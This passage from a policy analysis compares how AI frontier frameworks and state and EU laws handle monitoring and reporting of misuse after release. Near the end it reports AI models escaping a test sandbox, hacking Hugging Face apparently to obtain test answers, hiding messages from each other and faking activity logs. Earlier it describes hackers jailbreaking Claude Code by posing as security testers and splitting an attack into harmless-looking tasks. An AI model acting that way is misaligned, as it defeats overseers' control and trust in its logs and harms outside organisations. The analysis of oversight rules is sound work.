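OpenAI describes incident handling in more detail. When staff learn of a possible incident, they follow an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether it qualifies, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then establish the root cause, scope and impact, and "if necessary, take action" to contain the incident. Staff also check whether any law requires a report. If so, OpenAI "will gather relevant information" and report by the legal deadline.

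The hospital attack would probably go through this whole process, because the plan covers more kinds of incident than the law requires OpenAI to report. The company would then tell the EU's AI Office but have no duty to tell California, whose definition excludes attacks that a person directs. However, the details needed to judge how well the process works are in the internal plan. The published framework doesn't set out the severity levels or how quickly staff must respond to each, and it doesn't mention closing accounts.

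OpenAI's promise to reassess a released model is also looser than the Code of Practice it is meant to reflect. The Code exempts unchanged models from the six-monthly update, but the exemption depends on a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the capabilities alone "have not materially changed". If OpenAI connected an old model to new tools, it could therefore skip the update under its own framework but not under the Code. The Code still applies to OpenAI as a signatory, so the difference would mainly matter to someone relying on the public framework to learn what the company must do.

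Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most cautiously worded of the three. The company says it will develop safeguards for models that reach dangerous levels of capability, and that these safeguards "may include" monitoring, account moderation, user verification and fixes for jailbreaks. After release, its risk assessments and safeguards "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring". The framework is firmer about material changes to a safety case, which is Google's structured argument that the risks are acceptable. Such changes "will be submitted" to an internal body for review, but only after Google has decided to make them.

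Google makes a stronger statement in its yearly responsibility report, which describes "continuous post-launch monitoring" in which automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse of its consumer products (Google, 2026). Staff also examine logs and follow social media. This is closer to what a hospital would want, but it isn't in the framework that Google has to follow under SB 53.

| After release | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
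|---|---|---|---|
| Role under SB 53 | Voluntary; a separate compliance framework applies | The company's SB 53 framework | Presumably the company's SB 53 framework |
| Monitoring use | "will maintain or improve on" protections against chemical and biological weapons, including threat intelligence | has "measures in place to monitor for" possible incidents | safeguards "may include" monitoring |
| Acting on accounts | Recommended to the industry | teams "take action" on incidents "if necessary"; accounts not mentioned | safeguards "may include" account moderation |
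| Reassessing risks and safeguards | "will publish" a Risk Report every 3–6 months | "will update" the Model Report "as appropriate" if its basis no longer holds (EU only) | assessments and safeguards "may be updated" |
| Telling governments | Will share policy recommendations on novel chemical and biological threats | "will gather" information and report where the law requires it | "aim to share" information about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
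| Publishing cases of misuse | No commitment | No commitment | No commitment |

None of the three companies firmly promises in these documents to tell a government about misuse that the law doesn't already require it to report. Google's "aim to share" depends on what a model can do, so it could apply before anyone has misused the model and might not apply after a serious attack with a weaker one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as promising to notify the US government in certain circumstances, but version 3.4 doesn't contain that promise.

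### How SB 53 hardens a promise

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large frontier developers to write, implement, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must cover, among other topics, how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The Act sets no minimum level of monitoring, but a developer that sets one in its framework must meet it.

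The law supports the duty to comply by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, if they have a framework, about how they are implementing and complying with it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. According to Mondaq, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failures to meet the framework requirements.

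Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a trained reviewer will examine every account flagged for cyberattacks within 48 hours. On 1 March its classifiers flag the hospital gang, but the reviewers have a backlog and nobody opens the file until 12 March, after the attack. The late review violates the developer's own framework, so the attorney general could sue even though the attack isn't a critical safety incident. If the developer also told customers on 5 March that it was meeting its 48-hour target, when its managers knew about the backlog, that could be a separate violation.

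Now suppose a rival's framework reads, "We may review flagged accounts as appropriate." That wording doesn't require a review, so the rival would not have broken its framework even if the same gang used its model, the file also went unopened for 11 days, and the same hospitals turned ambulances away.

The first developer could argue that the act concerns catastrophic risk, so the state can enforce only the parts of a framework that address it. The penalty clause covers failure to comply with the framework and has no such limit, but a court might still read it in light of the act's purpose. A developer can strengthen its position by stating that its framework covers only catastrophic risks as the act defines them. It would then have promised nothing about most of the hacking and fraud people commit with released models.

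Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. In the example, only an employee is likely to know how long the file went unopened.

### The incentive to promise less

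The developer that promised a 48-hour review was trying harder than its rival but faces more legal risk. Its lawyers would have good reason to suggest replacing "within 48 hours" with "promptly", or "will" with "may". SB 53 doesn't prevent this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval. The act doesn't make clear whether the old promise binds the company until the new version is published.

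Anthropic wrote before the act took effect that the act "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". This is accurate in that a company that weakens its promises has to do so publicly and give a reason, which journalists or competitors can then ask about. It also can't drop critical safety incidents from its framework, because the act requires the framework to cover them. But it can still replace a specific number in a commitment with vaguer wording.

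Many frameworks were already vague before the law gave companies a reason to keep them that way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because those industries have had decades of practice. The study's more relevant finding is that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them, a difficulty an attorney general would also face in court.

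*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Without such a standard, a developer could keep a promise to have a monitoring system even if the system missed most misuse.

Several things limit the incentive. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it, so the fine alone is unlikely to determine how a company words its framework. A large customer may prefer a supplier with specific commitments. New York's requirement to describe the handling of incidents "in detail" will make a bare "as appropriate" harder to defend there. In Europe, the AI Office can object if a signatory's framework is inadequate.

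In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and manipulation from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would deal with them through its terms of service, restrictions on political campaigning and monitoring of use after release. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation again, as the European Code of Practice requires. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", so this binding document promises little about manipulation.

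Keeping two documents has safety benefits as well as legal ones. A company can set ambitious goals in a voluntary policy without risking a lawsuit each time it misses one, and it might not publish those goals if they were binding. But the public may assume that the state can enforce the voluntary policy. If Anthropic failed to maintain the protections it promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the attorney general would need to find the same promise in the compliance framework or show that the company had misled people about catastrophic risk.

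A monitoring duty in the statute would remove the disadvantage of promising more, because every competitor would have to meet it. OpenAI has asked for a similar duty, but only for models that are still in training or under evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal followed the Hugging Face hack and wouldn't require developers to look for misuse by customers.

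### How the wording has changed

Companies have revised their frameworks several times since 2025, and some of the changes weaken promises about what happens after release.

Google has narrowed the conditions for reassessing a model. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), the company said it would conduct a further risk assessment of a new version of a model if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Under version 3.1 (April 2026), Google must also believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. For example, an updated model that is clearly better at writing malicious code would have needed a new assessment under version 3.0, but Google can now skip the full assessment if it believes that its existing safeguards still suffice.

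Its language on safeguards has also softened. In a February 2025 blog post on version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that "we continue to review and update the safeguards and safety case after deployment". By November, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the framework provided that they "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The blog post was only a summary, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between versions 3.0 and 3.1. The softer wording was also in place before SB 53 took effect, so it is hard to attribute to the act.

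Version 3.1 is only partly a retreat. Google added a lower level of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk at which it has to apply safeguards, so some models now get safeguards they wouldn't have had under version 3.0. It also named incident information as a possible reason for updating its safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes it as an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

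Anthropic changed its framework the most. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company had originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, and recommendations that it hopes the whole industry will adopt.

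The rewrite came less than two months after SB 53 made frameworks binding, but the timing doesn't show that the law caused it. Anthropic attributes the change to competition, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. The company had already moved its legal duties into the compliance framework, so it had less need to weaken the voluntary policy for legal reasons. Even so, a company in Anthropic's position can now withdraw a voluntary promise without breaking SB 53, as long as the promise isn't also in its compliance framework.

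### Threat reports are voluntary

Much of what the public knows about misuse of released models comes from threat reports, in which developers describe the criminals and state-backed groups they have caught misusing their models. The Future of Life Institute lists two that Anthropic published in 2025, a report on misuse monitoring in March and a threat intelligence report in August. The institute also notes that Anthropic publishes figures on banned accounts, appeals and requests from law enforcement.

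No state law requires developers to publish threat reports. SB 53 requires transparency reports for new or substantially modified models, but a developer can comply without ever publishing a case of misuse. A company that stopped issuing threat reports would violate the act only if it had promised them in its framework, and neither OpenAI nor Google has done so.

Developers also share information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. It covers only risks to national security and public safety. If one member caught the hospital gang, it could warn the others before the gang opened accounts with them, but the warning wouldn't count as a report to the state. Anthropic says the forum announced plans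 in 2026 to include a broader range of outside organisations.

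## A duty to look for misuse compared with a duty to report what is known

An active monitoring duty requires a developer to look for misuse whether or not it has learned of any. A knowledge-triggered reporting duty begins only when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe that one occurred. If a developer reports nothing all year because it never checks its logs, a regulator could fault it under an active duty but not under a knowledge trigger, even if criminals used its model every day.

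The EU's rules come closest to imposing a duty to look for misuse. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to track serious incidents as well as report them. A signatory of the Code of Practice that did no monitoring would break its commitments even in a year without incidents.

In the three American states, the duty to report depends on what the developer knows. State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a report once the developer discovers a reportable incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the act of the Illinois General Assembly require one once the developer learns of facts that support a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred. None of the three reporting sections requires a developer to look for such facts.

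State law regulates the search for misuse indirectly, through the developer's frontier AI framework. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a large developer's framework to cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", among other topics. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) treats failing to follow the framework as a violation, just as it does failing to report an incident. California has a similar rule, and Illinois will from 2028. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so their duty to report depends entirely on what they happen to learn.

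New York's RAISE bill, as passed in June 2025, would have gone further. According to National Law Review, it would have required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would have struggled to show that its safeguards were appropriate without checking how people got around them. The 2026 amendment dropped the safeguards requirement.

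### Why a knowledge trigger can reward not looking

California's legislature found that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI. Such systems can do this only if developers notice the incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues for reporting because developers have significant access to safety-critical information, which governments and outside experts need to identify new risks. The developer is therefore often best placed to discover misuse, but when the duty to report depends on what it knows, each discovery adds to its reporting burden.

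A simple example with invented figures shows the problem. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of a reportable incident. Monitoring costs $2 million a year and always finds the incident. Reporting an incident costs $10 million in legal work, repairs and lost customers. If the developer doesn't monitor, there is a 20% chance that police, victims or journalists trace the incident to its model anyway, and the developer then has to report it at the same $10 million cost.

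A developer that looks for misuse can expect to pay $2.5 million a year ($2 million plus 5% of $10 million), while one that doesn't look can expect to pay $100,000 (20% of 5% of $10 million). The fine for failing to report makes no difference, because a developer that doesn't know about an incident hasn't failed to report it.

An active duty adds a possible fine for not looking. Let *C* be the yearly cost of monitoring, *p* the chance of an incident, *q* the chance that outsiders trace it and *R* the cost of reporting it. If a regulator catches a developer that isn't monitoring with probability *a* and fines it *F*, looking is cheaper only when

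*aF* > *C* + *p*(1 − *q*)*R*

With the figures above, the right-hand side is $2.4 million, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't be enough even if the developer were certain to be fined. New York's penalty can reach $3 million for repeat violations, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. A fine of that size would be enough only if the state caught the developer more than 80% of the time.

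| Rule | Expected yearly cost of looking | Expected yearly cost of not looking |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge trigger only | $2.5 million | $0.1 million |
| Active duty, with a 25% chance of a $1 million fine | $2.5 million | $0.35 million |
| Active duty, with a 25% chance of a $20 million fine | $2.5 million | $5.1 million |
| Knowledge trigger, plus $100 million in lawsuits if outsiders trace a missed incident | $2.5 million | $1.1 million |
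| The same lawsuits, but outsiders trace half of all incidents | $2.5 million | $2.75 million |

The last two rows assume that nobody sues a developer that looked and reported, which is generous.

The model counts only the developer's costs. If the incident costs its victims $1 billion, the expected harm is $50 million a year, and spending $2 million on monitoring would be worthwhile for society even if it prevented only one such incident in 20. A duty that applies only once the developer knows of misuse does not make the developer take that harm into account.

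### Why developers look anyway

Large developers do monitor for misuse, so the model must leave out some of their reasons for doing so. Customers such as banks and hospitals may not want to buy from a company whose AI models criminals use freely. A developer can also use what it learns about attackers to improve its safeguards. As the table shows, lawsuits can make monitoring cheaper than not monitoring if outsiders are likely to trace the harm to the AI model. They are more likely to trace it after a shooting, when police search the attacker's devices, than after a cyberattack by someone who was never caught.

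The published evidence supports this reply, at least for one company. No state law required Anthropic to look for the hackers it describes in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Malpedia, a library of information on malware, lists 37 names for threat groups under another misuse report, which Anthropic published in September 2026. But a company that rarely looks for misuse has little to publish, so threat reports can't show how common neglect is.

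Company frameworks also weaken the incentive not to look for misuse. In the model, a binding promise to monitor works like a duty to look, but only up to the amount of monitoring the developer has promised.

Another possible remedy is constructive knowledge, a legal standard that treats people as knowing what a reasonable person in their position would have found out. New York and Illinois adopt only part of this standard. The developer must actually have learned the facts, so one that doesn't read its logs probably has no duty to report what is in them. But if a classifier flags a conversation about making a nerve agent and no employee opens it, a court would have to decide whether the company has "learned" anything.

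A full constructive-knowledge rule would resolve that question against the developer, but it would add only $10,000 a year to the expected costs of the developer in the model. That developer would risk an extra $1 million fine only if outsiders traced an incident it had missed. The rule would need much larger fines to work.

### Objections to compelled monitoring

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. If every developer had to monitor conversations, users couldn't avoid it by switching companies. The Code suggests logging methods that protect privacy, but to find out whether a user is really planning an attack, someone will eventually have to read what the user wrote.

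American lawmakers have long been wary of requiring companies to look for misuse. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but it expressly doesn't require them to search for it. One reason is that a search the government compels may count as a government search under the Fourth Amendment, which could make the evidence harder to use in court.

Cost is the other main objection. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning serious violence. A filter that catches 99 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about a million false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 40 people a year of full-time work. A large developer can afford that, but a start-up with $40 million in revenue would struggle. This is a good argument for adjusting the duty to the size of the company and the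 danger of the model, but a weaker argument for having no duty at all.

Reason Foundation argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that SB 53's reliance on disclosure and incident reporting leaves room for experimentation, which rigid technical requirements would not. It also expects the law to produce information that policymakers can use to refine the rules. These arguments are in tension, because a law that doesn't require developers to look for misuse may not produce much information about incidents. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving the government ways to verify their claims. For misuse after release, that approach depends heavily on companies choosing to look for it.

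### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the group is sponsored by the Chinese state, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The hackers had told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and their software split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

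Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with authorities it doesn't name.

Under the EU's Code, Anthropic probably had to report the successful break-ins to the AI Office. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. If Anthropic confirmed the first break-in soon after detecting the group, its initial report was due before the ten-day investigation ended.

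Article 55 may not have applied here, because it didn't yet cover older models and Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude the hackers used. A lawyer could also question whether stealing data counts as one of the harms the AI Act lists.

Even if SB 53 had already been in force, Anthropic would almost certainly have had no duty to tell Cal OES. In its account, Anthropic mentions no deaths or injuries and gives no estimate of the damage, let alone one above $1 billion. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the Illinois act share that threshold and wouldn't have required a report either.

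If the hackers had destroyed $2 billion worth of data at one company, the answer would depend on whether people had meaningfully overseen the attack. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and write code to exploit it. A person then took two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the break-in. People also authorised the use of stolen passwords and made the final decisions about which data to take.

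The developer could argue that these approvals were meaningful oversight, because the hackers decided whether to continue at each important stage. An attorney general could reply that nobody can supervise thousands of requests, made at several per second, in a few minutes of review. The developer probably has the better argument, since under the act the reporting rule applies only if there was no meaningful "oversight, intervention, or supervision". A largely automated attack could therefore fall outside the rule because a criminal approved its main steps.

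### How the rules treat near misses

Most of the attempted break-ins apparently failed. Under the Code, these are near misses and do not need separate reports, but data such as the number of failed attempts would belong in a full report on the successful break-ins.

In the text that Zacherl reproduces, signatories must also consider near misses when identifying systemic risks. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable, the signatory may have to review its whole framework before the yearly assessment.

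These rules also cover near misses involving similar models, including those of other companies. When Anthropic published its account, other signatories with comparable models had reason to check whether their own assessments still held. For example, a developer that had assumed its model couldn't run most of an attack without help would have had to reconsider.

The state laws have no category for near misses. The only event that must be reported even if it causes no harm is a model deceiving its own developer, and that does not cover this case, in which hackers deceived the model. The states would still have had no right to a report if Anthropic had stopped every break-in, or if the hackers had nearly shut down a power grid.

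Anthropic's detection of the attack supports the argument that developers look for misuse without being required to. But the attack's sustained activity eventually led to its detection, and by then the hackers had already launched their campaign. Outsiders also can't tell how many similar campaigns other developers have missed.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possibly furthering violent activities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account that month, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy*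 (2026). The company said it didn't alert the authorities because the account's use didn't show a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", as quoted in The Standard.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old behind the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and half-brother at home and then five students and an educator at a school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. About 25 other people were injured. A spokesman for the RCMP, the federal police, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

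She had also got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her (CFJC Today, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026).

None of the duties applied in June 2025. Even if all of them had, OpenAI wouldn't have had to report the account. Nobody had been hurt, so under the European rules the conversations would have been at most a near miss. The Code wouldn't have required OpenAI to monitor for planned shootings unless the company had added such violence to its list of systemic risks. Even if OpenAI's staff had thought an attack was imminent, the American states' 24-hour rule for imminent danger wouldn't have applied, because no critical safety incident had occurred.

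After the shooting, the European rules might have required a report to the AI Office, because one death is enough if the model indirectly led to it. The flagged conversations alone don't prove that it did. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes media reports from September 2026 that suggested ChatGPT had coached the shooter. If those reports are right, it would be much easier to argue that the model contributed to the deaths.

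Any model she used before the June 2025 ban was too old for Article 55 to apply yet, so only later conversations with a newer model could have led to a duty to report in February. It is also unclear whether deaths in Canada count. Article 55 doesn't state where the harm must occur, but OpenAI could argue that the AI Act is meant to protect people in the EU. If a newer model was involved, a cautious signatory would have reported within ten days of suspecting that the model had contributed to the deaths.

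California's law was in force on the day of the shooting and didn't require a report. The eight deaths and roughly 25 injuries are well below its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, even if every injury was serious. A higher toll wouldn't have triggered the requirement, because a person carried out the attack and used guns, not one of the weapons that the law lists. The New York and Illinois laws wouldn't have required a report either.

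| Event | EU Code of Practice | California | New York and Illinois, if in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful break-ins, September 2025 | Probably reportable to the AI Office within five days, if Article 55 covered the model | Not in force; no report even if it had been | No report |
| Failed break-ins in the same campaign | No separate report; related data belongs in the full report | The same | No report |
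| Flagged ChatGPT account, June 2025 | Not in force; at most a near miss | Not in force; no harm yet | No report |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | Possibly reportable to the AI Office within ten days, depending on the model, its contribution and the place of harm | In force; no report | No report |

A duty to monitor would have changed little in this case, because OpenAI was already monitoring. The law lacked a rule on when a developer must warn the police about a user who hasn't hurt anyone yet. The case also shows that monitoring creates a legal risk for the developer, which the simple model leaves out. OpenAI's decision to flag and ban the account is evidence of what the company knew, and people suing it can try to use that evidence. A developer that had never scanned for violence would have no such record. This risk gives companies a reason to act on what they find, but it could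 also tempt some of them to scan less.

### Canada's response

In February, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold for reports by AI companies. Federal ministers met OpenAI that month and described the meeting as "disappointing". *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote in a letter that the company would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI had thus lowered its threshold for referrals, but because the threshold is voluntary, the company could raise it again.

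In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. Fortune quotes Eby as calling the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

By July, affected families had sued OpenAI in California, according to AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). British Columbia filed its own lawsuit there in September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, Weichel reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). Sharma also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

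On 29 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija notes that it wasn't clear whether he meant the digital safety bill the government had already proposed or a separate law.

A national threshold like the one Eby wants would be another knowledge trigger, but much lower than those in the American states. In the simple model, a lower threshold makes more events reportable, so a company avoids more reports by not looking. If Canada required companies to refer dangerous users to the police but didn't require monitoring, a company could make fewer referrals by scanning fewer conversations. If Canada required both, the threshold would need to be high enough to keep most false alarms from reaching the police. OpenAI's staff thought in June 2025 that they were applying such a threshold.

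## How California's reporting rule fared in the incidents of 2026

The first public test of SB 53's reporting rule came in July 2026, from OpenAI's own testing rather than a customer's misuse of a model. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped their test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. They took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that August.

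The copies of OpenAI's models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside the company, without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI was already selling one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol. The case still matters for misuse because SB 53 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident whether a model is in testing or on the market.

### How the public found out

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

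Much of the later detail came from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. Their report covers only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

A report under SB 53 would have given the state some basic facts whether or not OpenAI wanted to share them. The public wouldn't have learned anything directly from it, because such reports are confidential. KQED pointed out in July that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had similar incidents without disclosing them, and Meta disclosed one within days.

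After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and disclosed three cases in which its model Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told legislators on 10 August that a partner company had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no access. She added that Claude hadn't broken out of its test environment, and that one of the models involved wasn't a frontier model (CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). SB 53 wouldn't have required a report about that model, however much harm it did.

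### Why the hack fell below the threshold

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, who runs Cal OES's homeland security division, said the OpenAI hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. He didn't explain which part of the definition was missing, but the published facts make this fairly clear for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
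|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | An unsupervised cyberattack, but harm far below the thresholds | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | The models escaped their test environment, but no reported injuries | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents hid messages and faked logs | Arguable |

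The hack closely fits the definition of catastrophic risk, except in the amount of harm. No person supervised the attack, and the models evaded their developer's control. But accounts mention no deaths or injuries and no damage approaching $1 billion. On a broader reading of the clause, smaller harm counts once a catastrophic risk has materialised, but somebody would still have to show that the attack could foreseeably have done more than $1 billion in damage.

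The hack seems to fit most naturally under loss of control, but that clause requires death or bodily injury. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary on the bill, notes that late amendments added this requirement. Without it, the hack would probably have been reportable. OpenAI might still have disputed the label, since its representative at the hearing, John Lindsay, said the company couldn't yet classify the event legally.

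Whether the deception clause applied is less clear, because it doesn't require harm. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The act excludes only deception that occurs in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggests when it says the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

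About 700 agents joined the attack, and a developer that can't trust its own logs will find it harder to stop another. The state could still conclude that the faked logs didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's statement at the hearing came before METR published its findings, so it doesn't settle whether this clause applied.

California's rule missed the July hack, and it is even less likely to catch a similar attack by a customer. If a criminal had told an agent running on a released model to carry out the same break-in, the agent would have been doing what its user wanted, so it would be harder to argue that anyone had lost control of it. The deception clause wouldn't apply if the agent hid nothing from the developer. That would leave only the catastrophic-risk clause, which has a very high threshold for harm and wouldn't apply if the criminal supervised the attack.

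### What officials and the law's author said

Snow acknowledged that the state knew about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through voluntary disclosures. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't give a number. Bauer-Kahan said SB 53 seemed to leave "gaping holes" in the information the state gets about serious cyberattacks. Snow said Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and had begun briefing developers on their duties.

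A spokesperson for the office later defended the rule, telling Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to collect a report on every security incident at an AI company.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, told KQED in July that the law was still strong, although more work remained. By September, he was arguing that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the hack because the bill could have been triggered in several ways. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thinks the yearly outside audits in that bill could have helped prevent the loss of control. Nobody can test that claim, but auditors would at least have had the right to inspect without an invitation from OpenAI.

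The governor's office rejected the criticism. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". ARI had argued the opposite in November 2025, listing a lack of "updateability" among the act's faults. ARI has the better argument on the reporting rule, because the act's yearly review doesn't include the definition of an incident, and changing that definition takes a new law. Newsom asked for recommendations on the definition only after the hack, which the rule didn't cover.

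### Proposals to change the rule

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin describes the company as the first major AI developer to do so. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that, besides the duty to monitor models in development, OpenAI wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

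The monitoring duty would have covered the July hack but not misuse of released models. However, OpenAI's description of an incident, a break-in that could expose another organisation's confidential information, would suit misuse well, because it sets no minimum number of victims and makes no exception for attacks that a person directs. OpenAI didn't ask for the description to apply to released models. If the legislature extended it to them, it would cover the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 and the attack on the hospitals, whose patient records are confidential.

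In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues ask California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They expect intrusions like those of 2026 to become more frequent and more consequential, and they value SB 53 mainly as a source of evidence for later rules. Their recommendation could cover misuse, since evidence about criminals' use of released models is as relevant to those rules as evidence about escaped test models. How much misuse it covered would depend on which incidents the legislature defined as serious.

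On 7 December, California legislators introduced two bills that would change the law much more. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), is co-sponsoring both. Neither bill is close to becoming law, because the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

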